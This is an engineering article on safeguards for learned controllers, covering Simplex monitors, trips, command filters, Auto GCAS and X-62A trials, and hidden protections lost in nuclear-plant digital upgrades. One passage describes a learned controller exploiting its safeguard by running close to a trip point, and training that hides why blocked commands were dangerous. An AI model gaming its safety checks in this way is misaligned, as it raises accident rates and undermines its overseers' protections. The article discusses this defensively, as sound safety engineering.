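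## How can a simple safeguard override a learned controller safely?

People who review a model's output miss many of its errors and can't react within a few milliseconds. When a sensor can measure the danger, an automatic device can overrule the learned controller in their place. It is difficult to make the device act early enough to prevent harm without repeatedly interrupting a controller that is working correctly.

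### The Simplex design

Simplex is a design for using a controller that nobody can prove safe. Engineers developed it in the 1990s to try out new controllers on dangerous machines, and Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) set out the general principle. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to keep one algorithm's safety while gaining another's features.

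In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove that a fast one is. They can still use the fast program if a small verified program lets it rearrange items but not change them, and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. Checking a list takes much less work than sorting it, so the parts that need a proof stay simple.

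A control command is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the machine would still be recoverable afterwards:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor reads the machine's state from the sensors and predicts where the command would take it.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple, verified controller could still bring the machine back to safety from there.
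4. If it could, the command goes through, even if it looks odd. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.
5. The monitor may return control to the complex controller once the machine is well inside the safe range.

The safety argument depends on the sensors, the monitor, the simple controller and the machine itself, but not on the learned controller. An engineer can retrain the learned controller without redoing the safety argument, as long as its faults can't corrupt or delay the simple parts.

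The simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the learned one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For example, a warehouse robot's fallback might only be able to brake.

A team replacing a deterministic controller may already have a good fallback in the old one. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example, although both of its controllers used conventional software. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the new controller, the aircraft was supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the old control laws could handle. The drawback of this approach is that the new controller can't operate in any condition from which the old one couldn't recover.

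Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built a small version with a neural network. A motor turned a horizontal arm, and the network had to balance a rod upright on the end of it. The fallback was a standard linear controller. The researchers estimated the states from which the fallback could recover and reduced them to one number:

instability index = xᵀPx

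Here x lists the two angles and their two speeds, and P is a grid of weights chosen by an optimisation program. The index is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced. Once the index reaches 1, the estimate no longer guarantees recovery. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and switched to the fallback when the index reached 1. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the fallback brought it back.

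### Where to set a trip

A trip is cruder than Simplex because it stops the process instead of handing it to another controller. Suppose a tank's level can rise by at most 2 cm a second, the inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close, and the level sensor can be wrong by 5 cm. The tank could keep filling at full speed until the valve has closed, so

distance below overflow = (fastest rise × closing time) + sensor error = (2 × 20) + 5 = 45 cm

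The trip must act when the sensor shows a level at least 45 cm below overflow. If the sensor reads 5 cm too low, the true level is then only 40 cm below overflow, and the liquid stops exactly at the rim. A real tank needs extra margin. For example, if the trip checks the level only once every 5 seconds, it needs another 10 cm.

Nothing in this sum describes the controller, so the setting works whatever commands the controller sends. But it does depend on the fastest rise and the closing time, and an upgrade can change either:

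| After the upgrade | Distance needed | Overshoot with the old setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 45 cm | None |
| The level can rise 3 cm a second | 65 cm | 20 cm |
| The valve takes 30 seconds to close | 65 cm | 20 cm |
| Both | 95 cm | 50 cm |

The inflow can also rise without new equipment. Perhaps the old controller never ran the pump above 80% of its capacity, which gave the figure of 2 cm a second. A learned controller that runs the pump at 100% raises the level by 2.5 cm a second, so the trip needs 55 cm. The trip relied on the old cap as a hidden safeguard, and the tank can now overflow even though nobody has changed the trip or the valve.

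Routine tests can miss this too. A technician who only confirms that the valve closes will pass one that has slowed from 20 seconds to 30. The test should measure the closing time and compare it with the figure used in the calculation.

### Filters that change the command

Stopping a process costs money and can itself be dangerous. A filter instead changes an unsafe command as little as possible. On the tank, a filter could allow full inflow until the level is 100 cm below overflow, then lower the maximum inflow steadily until it reaches zero at 60 cm below. At 80 cm, the filter would reduce a command for 2 cm a second to 1 cm a second, but leave a command for 0.5 cm a second unchanged. The trip at 45 cm would remain in case the filter, its sensor or the pump failed.

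Many filters search for the safe command closest to the one the controller wanted, which takes a lot of computing on a complicated machine. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used a cheaper method on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for testing. Their system, Guardrails, keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. It then blends two commands:

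command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

While the predicted path stays well clear of every limit, λ is 0 and the pilot notices nothing. As the path gets closer to a limit, λ rises towards 1, the value at which the backup manoeuvre has full control.

The researchers flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, g-force and the area the aircraft could enter. The pilot tried to break the limits, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within all of them. But in those flights Guardrails supervised a human pilot. The evidence for learned controllers comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), for example, tested a related filter on a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning.

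A filter also needs an accurate model of how the machine moves, whereas a trip only compares a reading with a threshold. If the aircraft is heavier than the model assumes, the filter will predict the wrong path. It is therefore best to keep a trip behind the filter, as on the tank.

### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the longest record in service. It overrides a human pilot using conventional algorithms, not machine learning. As Shapiro describes in *Point of Recovery*, the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a 5 g climb and returns control to the pilot. In one case, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet before the system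 pulled it up.

The programme nearly ended in the 1990s, when the Air Force halted it partly because accident figures left out how many hours each type of aircraft had flown. In 2003, a military doctor accounted for flying hours and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those accidents.

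Before the system entered service, test crews flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If the tests resembled real emergencies, this supports a failure chance below about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that a company executive gave the same count in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. A count of saves doesn't give a failure rate, which would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, when the pilot was unconscious, it is hard to attribute the recovery to anything but the system.

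The X-62A has carried learned controllers since late 2022. The Air Current reports that the Air Force gave the aircraft new computers for them but did not change its "safety trips". The trips date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly improve. He considered each AI test flight no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

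In 2023, AI agents on the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the programme made 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The pilots could disconnect the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but Kohler does not report how often the automatic trips acted, which would better show how much the AI needed them.

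In April 2026, an AI agent used live infrared data to fly 27 intercepts of another aircraft in eight flights (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). A parallel programme put an outside supplier's autonomous agent on board and tested rules meant to stop it from exceeding its operators' limits.

Test aircraft can have several layers of safeguards. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a plan for a neural network to fly one aircraft in formation with another. Software running alongside the network would prevent collisions, the test aircraft's own trips would form a second switching layer, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over from both.

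### A neural network backed by its old table

Sometimes the old controller is a complete lookup table, which allows a different kind of safeguard. ACAS X is a family of systems that tell pilots or drones how to avoid another aircraft. Each system uses a computed table that gives the best manoeuvre for each combination of positions, directions and speeds. Engineers thinned out the table for one drone version, ACAS Xu, by a factor of about 180, but it still takes over 2 GB, and a current flight computer may have only 512 MB of memory.

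Neural networks can approximate the table in far less space. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a set of 45 networks that needed about 3 MB but had not been proven to always prevent a collision.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combined a network with part of the original table. They compared the network's answer with the table's at every point and stored the table's answer wherever the two differed. When running, the system checks this small table of corrections first and uses the network only if there is no entry. The best networks matched the original table on at least 97% of the data. The combined system took up nearly 1,000 times less space than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and over ten times less for vertical ones, and it gave the original table's answer at every point.

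The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Aircraft also fly between those points, where the network could give a different, unchecked answer. An earlier version of the method verified whole regions, but only for fixed speeds and one moment in the encounter. Christensen and colleagues also used simplified open-source systems, and the full versions can have up to 10,000 times as many states. A network that matches the table will also repeat any unsafe outputs in it.

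A team that replaces a deterministic controller should keep the old controller's answers, even if the old hardware goes, because they can serve as the standard for checking the new controller. This method works best when the learned system is supposed to reproduce the old behaviour. If the upgrade is meant to change that behaviour, a mismatch with the old answers is not necessarily an error.

### Pumps that limit the dose

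The complex controller can be a person, as with the pumps Sha describes that let patients press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify that a patient in severe pain will use the button safely, so the pump has to stay safe whatever the patient does. A limit on the dose can ensure this without anyone having to judge whether a request is reasonable.

Automated insulin pumps use a cap and a fallback together. Software adjusts the dose using readings from a glucose sensor. A cap on how much the pump can deliver limits the harm from an undetected, falsely high reading, and the pump returns to a preset rate if the readings stop. It can't stop delivering insulin instead, because people with type 1 diabetes become dangerously ill without it. The preset rate also has to stay right for the patient. Much of this software uses conventional formulas, not machine learning, but a learned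 controller would need the same protections.

### How an override can fail

If the controller and the safeguard can both send commands to the same valve, the result may depend on whose command arrives last. Uber and Volvo had to resolve such a conflict between two braking systems. Nesti and colleagues avoided it by connecting the sensors and motor only to the simple side of the system, so the neural network could request a movement but never cause one directly. On the tank, a separate trip valve in the same pipe avoids the conflict without any software, because either valve can stop the flow. The controller should also receive a signal when something overrides it. Otherwise, it may keep increasing its commands because they have no effect, and send an extreme one when it regains control.

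A sensor shared by the controller and its monitor is harder to spot. Nesti and colleagues also tested a rover that drove down a corridor, with a monitor that used only lidar because camera images suffer in poor light. But the neural network steered by the same lidar distances, so neither would have detected an obstacle that the lidar missed. They recorded no such error, but they recommend a separate check for sensor faults. A different kind of sensor would be better still, such as a bumper switch on the rover or a float switch in the tank. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also favours using a different kind of sensor. The rover's two sides also ran on one chip, so a power failure could stop both.

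An override can also come too late for the simple controller to recover. The remedy is to predict the machine's next state, accounting for every delay. In the pendulum experiment, the slowest exchange with the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control cycle, so the monitor also checked that the network's messages were fresh. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because time was short and their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious. They never saw a late switch, but they advise designers to allow for one. A more thorough method, reachability analysis, calculates all the states the machine could reach in the near future, but it can need more computing power than a small controller has.

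The rover's limits, much like the tank's trip, depended on an assumption about speed. The rover could travel at up to about 3 metres a second, and the researchers tested the zones in front of it at close to that speed. They made the side zones smaller, partly because the neural network could not command more than 1 metre a second. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's commands, the rover still completed its 20-metre course without a collision. Anyone who installed a network that could command higher speeds would still need to retest the side zones.

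If control returns to the complex controller too soon, the machine can drift back to the limit and trigger the fallback again, causing repeated switching. Setting separate thresholds for taking over and handing back control prevents this. On the pendulum, the fallback took over at an index of 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. On the rover, a person had to acknowledge each safety stop before the network could drive again. A plant could combine these methods by letting the controller restart automatically after the first trip of the day and requiring an operator's approval after the second.

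Spurious trips are dangerous mainly because people respond by switching the safeguard off. To prevent this, the designers of Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. It acts at the last moment, so pilots can fly low or in close formation without setting it off. Waiting that long makes sense when an unnecessary 5 g climb could itself cause an accident. On the tank, an unnecessary stop does little harm, so the trip can act earlier. The rover's designers accepted smaller side zones because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. Where the budget allows, using three sensors and requiring two to agree will prevent one faulty sensor from causing or blocking a trip.

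A learned controller can also come to rely on the safeguard, for example by holding a vessel close to its trip point to improve yield. If the trip then has to act once a year, instead of once every ten years under the old controller, accidents become ten times as frequent even though the trip itself hasn't changed.

Training can make this more likely. A model trained with a filter always on may never learn that the blocked commands were dangerous, because nothing bad followed them. Training without limits creates a similar problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations for the X-62A's AI pilots at first had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the team had to add them before live flights.

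A developer can reduce the problem by penalising every override during training almost as heavily as the accident it prevented. Before deployment, the developer should run the model in simulation with the safeguard disconnected and count how often the model causes harm. Once the model is in service, the operator should compare the rate of overrides with the demand rate assumed in the safety calculation, and withdraw the model if the override rate is higher.

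### When there is nothing to measure or nowhere safe to go

An override works only if a sensor can measure the hazard. A level, a pressure or a height above the ground is easy to compare with a limit, but no sensor can tell that an AI system has outlined the wrong organ on a scan. A second learned model might check the outline, but it would make errors of its own. The National Academies make this point about detectors that use learned vision to recognise when a system has left the conditions it was designed for. Methods for detecting unfamiliar objects are also imperfect, because a model may not represent the feature that makes an object new.

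Auto GCAS uses satellite positioning and a stored map instead of learned vision, so it can protect only against terrain that the map contains. A new radio mast would probably not trigger it.

The other requirement is a safe state that the machine can reach in time. For the tank, this is a closed valve. A chemical reactor may keep heating after its feed has stopped, so it needs emergency cooling or a way to empty the vessel. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so the X-62A's safe state is steady flight with a trained pilot on board. Without that pilot, the same safeguard would need a fallback that can land the aircraft.

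A machine can also lose its last safe option gradually, without breaking any immediate limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing filters check for collisions or for leaving the road, not whether the vehicle can still complete its task. A delivery drone could avoid every obstacle and still fly too far to return on its remaining battery. The monitor could prevent this by comparing the remaining charge with what the drone needs to reach the nearest landing site, and turning it back while it can still get there.

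## What can records and hazard analysis reveal before a replacement?

A trip or a filter protects only against harms that somebody has identified. Before replacing a controller, a team therefore needs to know which harms the old system prevents, including any that the documents don't credit it with preventing. The plant's records contain some of this information, and a structured hazard analysis can uncover more.

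### An inventory that starts with the harm

A list of existing safeguards can't reveal a missing one, as Knight Capital's review showed, so it works better to start with the harms:

1. List the harms the equipment could cause if every output took its worst value at the worst moment. Ignore the existing protections for now, because a harm that "can't happen" may be one that a hidden safeguard prevents.
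2. For each harm, trace everything that now stops it, from the source of energy to the person who would get hurt. Include power supplies, wiring, mechanical stops, the top speed of a motor and the people who are normally nearby.
3. Write down what each protection depends on, such as a sensor, compressed air or someone on the night shift.
4. Compare the list with the new design. Mark each protection that the replacement removes, bypasses or makes share a component with something else. Also mark any that may act too late because the new system runs faster.
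5. Give each protection an owner, who answers for it until the new system is in service.

In an invented example, a tank of flammable solvent has a stirrer and an electric heater at the bottom. A thermostat switches the heater through a relay. Whoever wired the tank powered the relay from the stirrer's circuit, perhaps because it was nearest, so the heater also goes off when the stirrer's breaker trips. Without stirring, the solvent around the heater would overheat while the thermometer near the top still read low. A separate cutout turns the heater off at a fixed temperature, but it sits beside the thermometer and would measure the same cool liquid. The planned learned controller will drive the heater through a new power unit with its own supply.

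The inventory entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Solvent overheats around the heater and catches fire after the stirrer stops |
| Safeguard | The heater relay loses power when the stirrer's breaker trips |
| Depends on | The wire from the stirrer's circuit, and the breaker tripping. No protection if the stirrer's shaft breaks while the motor keeps running |
| Last demand | 14 March 2025. The heater went off as well, but the maintenance log mentions only a stirrer reset |
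| Effect of the upgrade | Bypassed, because the new heater supply doesn't pass through the breaker |
| Owner | Site electrical engineer |

Filling in the third row exposed a weakness in the old protection. The team could copy the old wiring, but a sensor that shuts off the heater whenever the shaft stops turning would cover both cases. The last row matters because people tend not to act on information when no one is responsible for it, as with the email about the sensing lines in the Merrimack Valley.

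### What each record can show

For the tank, the piping drawing shows the heater, stirrer and thermometer but not the link between their circuits. The wiring drawing shows the link only if the electrician updated the drawing, so someone should trace the actual wires, starting with the circuits that the upgrade will cut.

Trip and alarm histories show the demand rate and what the plant was doing before each demand. If a trip acted twice a year until 2015 and has not acted since, somebody probably changed something in 2015, and that change may itself be a safeguard. But these histories cover only devices that send a signal, so the heater link would not appear in them.

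Maintenance logs can fill part of this gap. A part that keeps needing a reset or replacement may be protecting something, as the fuses on Chicago's Therac-20 were. Override logs show which safeguards people switched off to work. Frequent overrides can mean that a limit is set wrongly, or that operators were doing the safeguard's job by hand while it was off. In both cases, the safeguard contributed less to the plant's good record than it seems to have.

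A near-miss report is useful mainly because it records what stopped the event. If an operator smelled solvent on a routine walk and shut a valve, the walk belongs in the inventory of safeguards.

Old change requests often give the reason for a limit, and the rejected ones may be the most informative. An engineer who once refused to raise a pump's cap from 80 to 100 probably explained why. If no request survives, the code history may show when the cap was set, and the team can search the incident and maintenance records from the weeks before. A burst pipe in that period would be a strong clue to the reason for the cap.

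The stored code may differ from the code that is running. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an example in *Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993). In July 1992, a supplier's technician reinstalled the conventional software of a backup protection system at the Indian Point 3 reactor in New York. The plant had not kept its own version, so the technician adapted an uncontrolled copy and put a required 40-second delay in the wrong place. Nobody documented the change or retested the logic properly. Under certain conditions, the error would have kept emergency feedwater pumps from starting automatically. It went unnoticed until a routine test almost six months later.

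### When a safeguard has no recorded trips

A safeguard can have no recorded trips for at least three reasons. It may be unneeded, it may be broken, or it may be keeping people away from the limit.

A test from the sensor to the final device can show whether a silent safeguard is broken. The NRC notice describes another case involving ordinary software, in which silence alone was not enough to tell. At the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey, an operator's mistyped command stopped the control room's alarm panel from updating. The operators noticed 90 minutes later, when a separate printer recorded a change that the panel did not show.

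Deterrence is harder to recognise. Suppose a trip stops a centrifuge at 3,000 revolutions a minute, and restarting takes four hours. Operators will learn to stay below perhaps 2,900. The trip then never acts, even though it is why they are careful. If speed records show many readings just below the limit and none above it, something is probably holding the speed back. If the centrifuge has never exceeded 2,000, the trip may be unnecessary, or a small motor or a software cap may be keeping the speed down. The team should find out which, because the upgrade may replace the motor or delete the cap.

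A learned controller won't share the operators' caution unless its training penalised trips, so the same trip could suddenly face frequent demands.

### What digital replacements lost in nuclear plants

Some protective properties of old equipment never appear in records because nobody knew about them. Nuclear regulators have published detailed accounts of replacements that lost such properties. All of these replacements involved ordinary digital electronics or software, not machine learning.

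At Beaver Valley Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, two "load sequencers" connected emergency equipment to the diesel generators in six timed steps over a minute. The original electromechanical timers did not keep time consistently, so in 1990 the owner replaced them with microprocessor timers. In November 1993 both sequencers failed in tests two days apart. NRC (1993) traced the failures to voltage spikes that nearby relays produced whenever they switched off, which locked up the microprocessors. In an accident with a loss of outside power, emergency cooling would not have started automatically, and in some accidents operators might not have been able to start it by hand in time.

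Engineers fitted diodes to suppress the spikes, but the diodes also made the relays release more slowly, and a feedwater pump then started at the wrong step. The sequence had therefore depended on a second property, the relays' release time. The NRC inspectors noted that engineers already knew in 1990 that microprocessors were sensitive to voltage disturbances, but neither the specification nor the acceptance tests had covered this adequately.

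A similar loss at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina was harder to foresee. The manufacturer of a timing relay had replaced an obsolete chip with a programmable one in 2009 or 2010. The supplier's report, which the regulator published as *Potentially Unqualified Component in Certain Allen Bradley Timing Relays* (2015), shows that the part number, the data sheet and the relay's appearance stayed the same. The supplier had tested relays for properties such as operating voltage, insulation and size, but those tests would not reveal that the new chip was sensitive to interference.

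*ACRS Briefing* (Cain, 2016), by an NRC inspector, describes an emergency generator whose breaker failed to close during a test in March 2015. Staff fitted new relays, and the generator passed. But they had connected a recorder across one relay, and it happened to absorb the voltage spikes. The generator failed when they repeated the test five days later. All nine relays in the storeroom "chattered" (opened and closed rapidly), while an original relay put back into another generator did not. The first generator's relay had also chattered in 2013, but the breaker had still closed, so the warning led to no repair.

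The Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden lost two properties of its old equipment when that equipment was replaced. On 25 July 2006, a short circuit outside the plant sent a surge into its electrical systems. The surge knocked out two of the four battery-backed power supplies. Two of the four diesel generators then could not connect because they needed power from those supplies. The reactor shut down automatically, and operators restored the missing power by hand after 22 minutes. The core stayed adequately cooled throughout.

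According to the Swedish nuclear training company KSU (2007), the battery-backed units had replaced mechanical equipment that withstood electrical disturbances better. The old equipment had probably filtered out brief surges, because heavy rotating machines tend to smooth them. The plant had also installed new relays in 2005 to disconnect the generators when their frequency fell too low. Unlike the old relays, the new ones worked only if the three phases of the current were in the correct order, and they weren't. With working relays, the plant would have switched to another supply automatically.

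One surge at Forsmark disabled parts of several systems that were supposed to be independent, although the remaining safety layers coped. In *At Forsmark Multiple Safety Layers were Effective in protecting the reactor*, Reisch (2006) argues that the press made too much of some trivial failures, but he also explains why nobody had noticed the weakness. Staff had tested each new electronic unit separately and never all of them together. The plant had once been required to disconnect itself from the grid and watch how its own supplies responded, but that practice had lapsed.

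A replacement can also remove the separation between systems. NRC's *Embedded Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems* (2016) describes how both recirculation pumps stopped at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama in August 2006. Their digital speed controllers had malfunctioned because of heavy traffic on the plant's computer network, probably from a faulty controller in a water-treatment system. That fault could not have reached the pumps through the equipment the plant had when it started up in 1977.

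Like accident reports, these accounts leave out the replacements that worked, and in *Use of NUMARC/EPRI TR-102348, Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (1995), the NRC expects well-implemented digital systems to be more reliable. The cases still suggest asking how any replacement part responds to electrical noise, how quickly it switches, what it needs from its supply and what else shares its connections.

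### Three methods on one tank

Records also contain little about hazards that have never come close to causing harm. A team has to reason from the design to find these hazards.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team works through a drawing one part at a time and combines words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and mixing. For "no mixing" in the solvent tank, the team would ask what could stop the stirrer, what would happen next and what protects against it. They would probably identify the overheating but could still miss the wiring link, because a full HAZOP normally uses the piping and instrument diagram. *Plant modification / Change procedures*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), indicates that this is the usual drawing. The team might also assume that the temperature cutout deals with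 the problem.

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) can estimate how much the link reduces risk. If the stirrer's breaker trips once every two years and the link fails 1 time in 100, the link would fail to respond to a trip once every 200 years on average. The cutout doesn't count as another layer of protection because it doesn't measure the hot liquid.

before the upgrade: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years

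after the upgrade: 0.5 a year, or once in two years

An analyst who didn't know about the link, and wrongly gave the cutout a failure chance of 1 in 100, would calculate once in 200 years both before and after the upgrade, so the upgrade would appear to change nothing. LOPA depends on someone having already found the right scenario and safeguards, so it usually follows a HAZOP.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands, whether or not any part has failed. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, developed it. The analyst draws a diagram of what controls what and which information comes back. For each command, the analyst then asks whether harm could follow if the controller:

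- doesn't give it when it is needed
- gives it when it is dangerous
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

On the tank, "heat on" is dangerous while the stirrer is stopped, so the analyst next asks why the controller would give that command. The diagram contains a temperature signal but nothing from the stirrer, so even a controller that works perfectly will add heat when the reading is low. The heater must therefore be off unless the stirrer is turning. The analysis shows that the new system needs this rule even if nobody ever finds the old wire, which helps when the records are poor. The NRC includes STPA among the approaches to unanticipated interactions in digital control systems. STPA doesn't produce a frequency, so LOPA is still useful for deciding how dependable the new interlock has to be.

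All three methods could have missed the problems at Forsmark. A HAZOP team might have applied "reverse" to the order of the phases, and an STPA analyst might have asked why a relay would fail to disconnect a generator, but both would have needed someone who knew that the new relays depended on the phase order. LOPA could have given false reassurance if the analyst had multiplied the failure chances of the four supplies as if they were independent, since the same surge could reach all of them. SKI, Sweden's nuclear safety regulator, noted that the plant's safety report had not analysed such an event.

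Hazard counts are hard to use for ranking the methods, because one team may list as five hazards what another lists as one. A better comparison would give teams using different methods the same old design, hide its later failures from them, and count how many of those failures each team predicted. The teams would also need a similar mix of people, since an electrician who knows the tank might help more than a change of method.

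### Specifications, and the change that nobody reviews

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses 34 incidents involving control systems. The analysis dates from the first edition in 1995, so it concerns conventional controls. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the stage at which the primary cause arose:

| Stage | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
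| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The percentages correspond to 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 incidents. Even if these incidents were a random sample, the true share for specification could be between about 27% and 62%. HSE also used the cases to illustrate preventable failures, so they may not be typical. Still, a replacement project involves a new specification and changes to a running plant, so it is exposed to both of the largest categories.

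*Control*, a chapter of the accident handbook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a faulty specification. A site used its ordinary water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm so that staff could switch to another supply. Someone closed off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The site needed to know whether water was available, and the alarm measured only pressure. A learned system trained to reproduce the old alarm would make the same mistake, so the team should base the new system's specification on the harm to be prevented rather than on the old device.

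The main defence against unsafe changes is *management of change*, a formal review before anyone alters a plant. The proposer explains the change and its purpose, specialists look for new hazards, and a manager with the authority to refuse decides whether it goes ahead. Staff then update the drawings and procedures. HSE lists six stages of hazard study, from identifying the major hazards to a safety audit after a few months of operation, and considers them as relevant to modifications as to new plants. A site's written procedure should set how much study a change needs, based on the hazard, the extent of the change and the worst accident it could cause.

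Most such procedures exempt a *replacement in kind*, a new part that meets the same specification as the old one. Without this exemption, staff would need a review even to replace a bolt, and would soon stop taking reviews seriously. But the exemption works only if the specification includes everything that matters, and by definition it omits a hidden safeguard. An LED traffic signal can match a bulb in colour and brightness without producing the heat that cleared the snow. The Brunswick relay even had the same part number as the one it replaced.

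In a 1992 draft, the NRC said that essentially every digital replacement of safety equipment needed its approval in advance. After objections, it issued a letter in 1995 that let plants make many simple replacements without approval. A plant must still ask if it is uncertain whether the new equipment is more or less safe than the old. In the same letter, the NRC tells plants to write down the reasoning behind engineering judgements, because other people may find them hard to understand later. If earlier engineers had done this everywhere, there would be fewer hidden safeguards to look for.

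Later guidance covers two more ways reviewers can miss a loss. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a US industry group, asks reviewers to consider what happens when one digital device takes over the functions of several separate ones (NEI, 2020). The NRC no longer accepts a part with an embedded digital device as purely hardware, and warns that purchasing documents may not mention the device.

A learned controller is never a replacement in kind for a deterministic one, but related changes may still be wrongly exempted from management of change as replacements in kind. The project may buy a new sensor as like-for-like even though it smooths its signal less than the old one. After launch, staff may install a retrained model as a routine software update because it has the same inputs and outputs as the previous version. Each retrained version should still go through management of change.

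A procedure for replacing parts only helps if people follow it. After the Forsmark incident, SKI and SSI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007) reported that the company had not correctly followed its own management system for technical changes and tests. Someone who wants a part installed quickly has a reason to describe it as identical to the old one, so someone else should decide whether it is.

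## What can observation and trial running reveal that records miss?

Drawings, logs and change requests cover equipment much better than they cover the work people do around it. Some of that work looks clerical, but automating it can remove a protection even if no device on the drawings changes. The best-known studies of such losses come from air traffic control and hospitals, and involve conventional software, not machine learning.

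### What the paper strips did

Air traffic controllers traditionally keep a strip of paper for each flight in a rack beside the radar screen. The strip lists the flight's route, height and expected times, and the controller writes on it after agreeing a change with the pilot. In the 1990s, many engineers wanted to move the strips onto a screen. One engineering manager called paper strips "old-fashioned", but controllers kept rejecting the replacements.

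Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* describes four months with a team of air traffic controllers at Athis Mons, near Paris, and visits to seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands. The engineers Mackay spoke to thought paper flight strips mattered because of the information on them, but handling the strips mattered at least as much to the controllers.

When a new paper strip came out of the printer, an air traffic controller had to pick it up, put it in a holder and choose a place for it, which made the controller notice the flight. The controllers then checked every aircraft in turn, on the radar and on the strips, whether they had one aircraft or two dozen. Several feared that software that removed this routine would make quiet periods so dull that they would stop paying attention. Controllers also used the rack as a memory aid, putting the strips of two conflicting flights next to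 each other or pushing a strip sideways. Most controllers who took over a desk touched each strip first.

The strips also let two people coordinate without talking. A planning controller with a new strip could keep it out of the radar controller's sight if it didn't matter yet, move it to the edge of the radar controller's view if it would matter soon, or lay it on top of the rack if it was urgent. When the team split a busy area between two desks, whoever picked up a strip was responsible for that aircraft, and everyone nearby could see who that was. A specification that listed the information on a strip would leave out these uses.

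Mackay did not measure safety, so the study can't show that removing the strips would cause accidents. Paper also has its own risks. One student stuffed a strip into a pocket and briefly forgot where it was. *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems* (Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger, 2020) reports that digital strips have since replaced paper in Europe's control centres for lower airspace, where earlier studies had predicted a radical change in how controllers work. Paper has not disappeared, though. *Back to the Future* (Domogala, 2024) describes a company selling strips and holders at an air traffic trade fair in Geneva.

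### Reminders that nobody read any more

Hospitals went through a similar change when doctors began ordering drugs by computer. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, by Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, reports a study of one such system at a 750-bed American teaching hospital from 2002 to 2004. The researchers interviewed and shadowed staff, surveyed 261 junior doctors, and identified 22 ways the system made errors more likely.

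One of these involved a safeguard that was still in place. The hospital generally approved antibiotics for three days, and on the second day staff put a sticker on the patient's paper chart to remind the doctor to renew the approval. But doctors now ordered drugs from the electronic chart, so they missed the stickers. In the survey, 83% of respondents had seen an unintended gap in antibiotic treatment in the previous three months.

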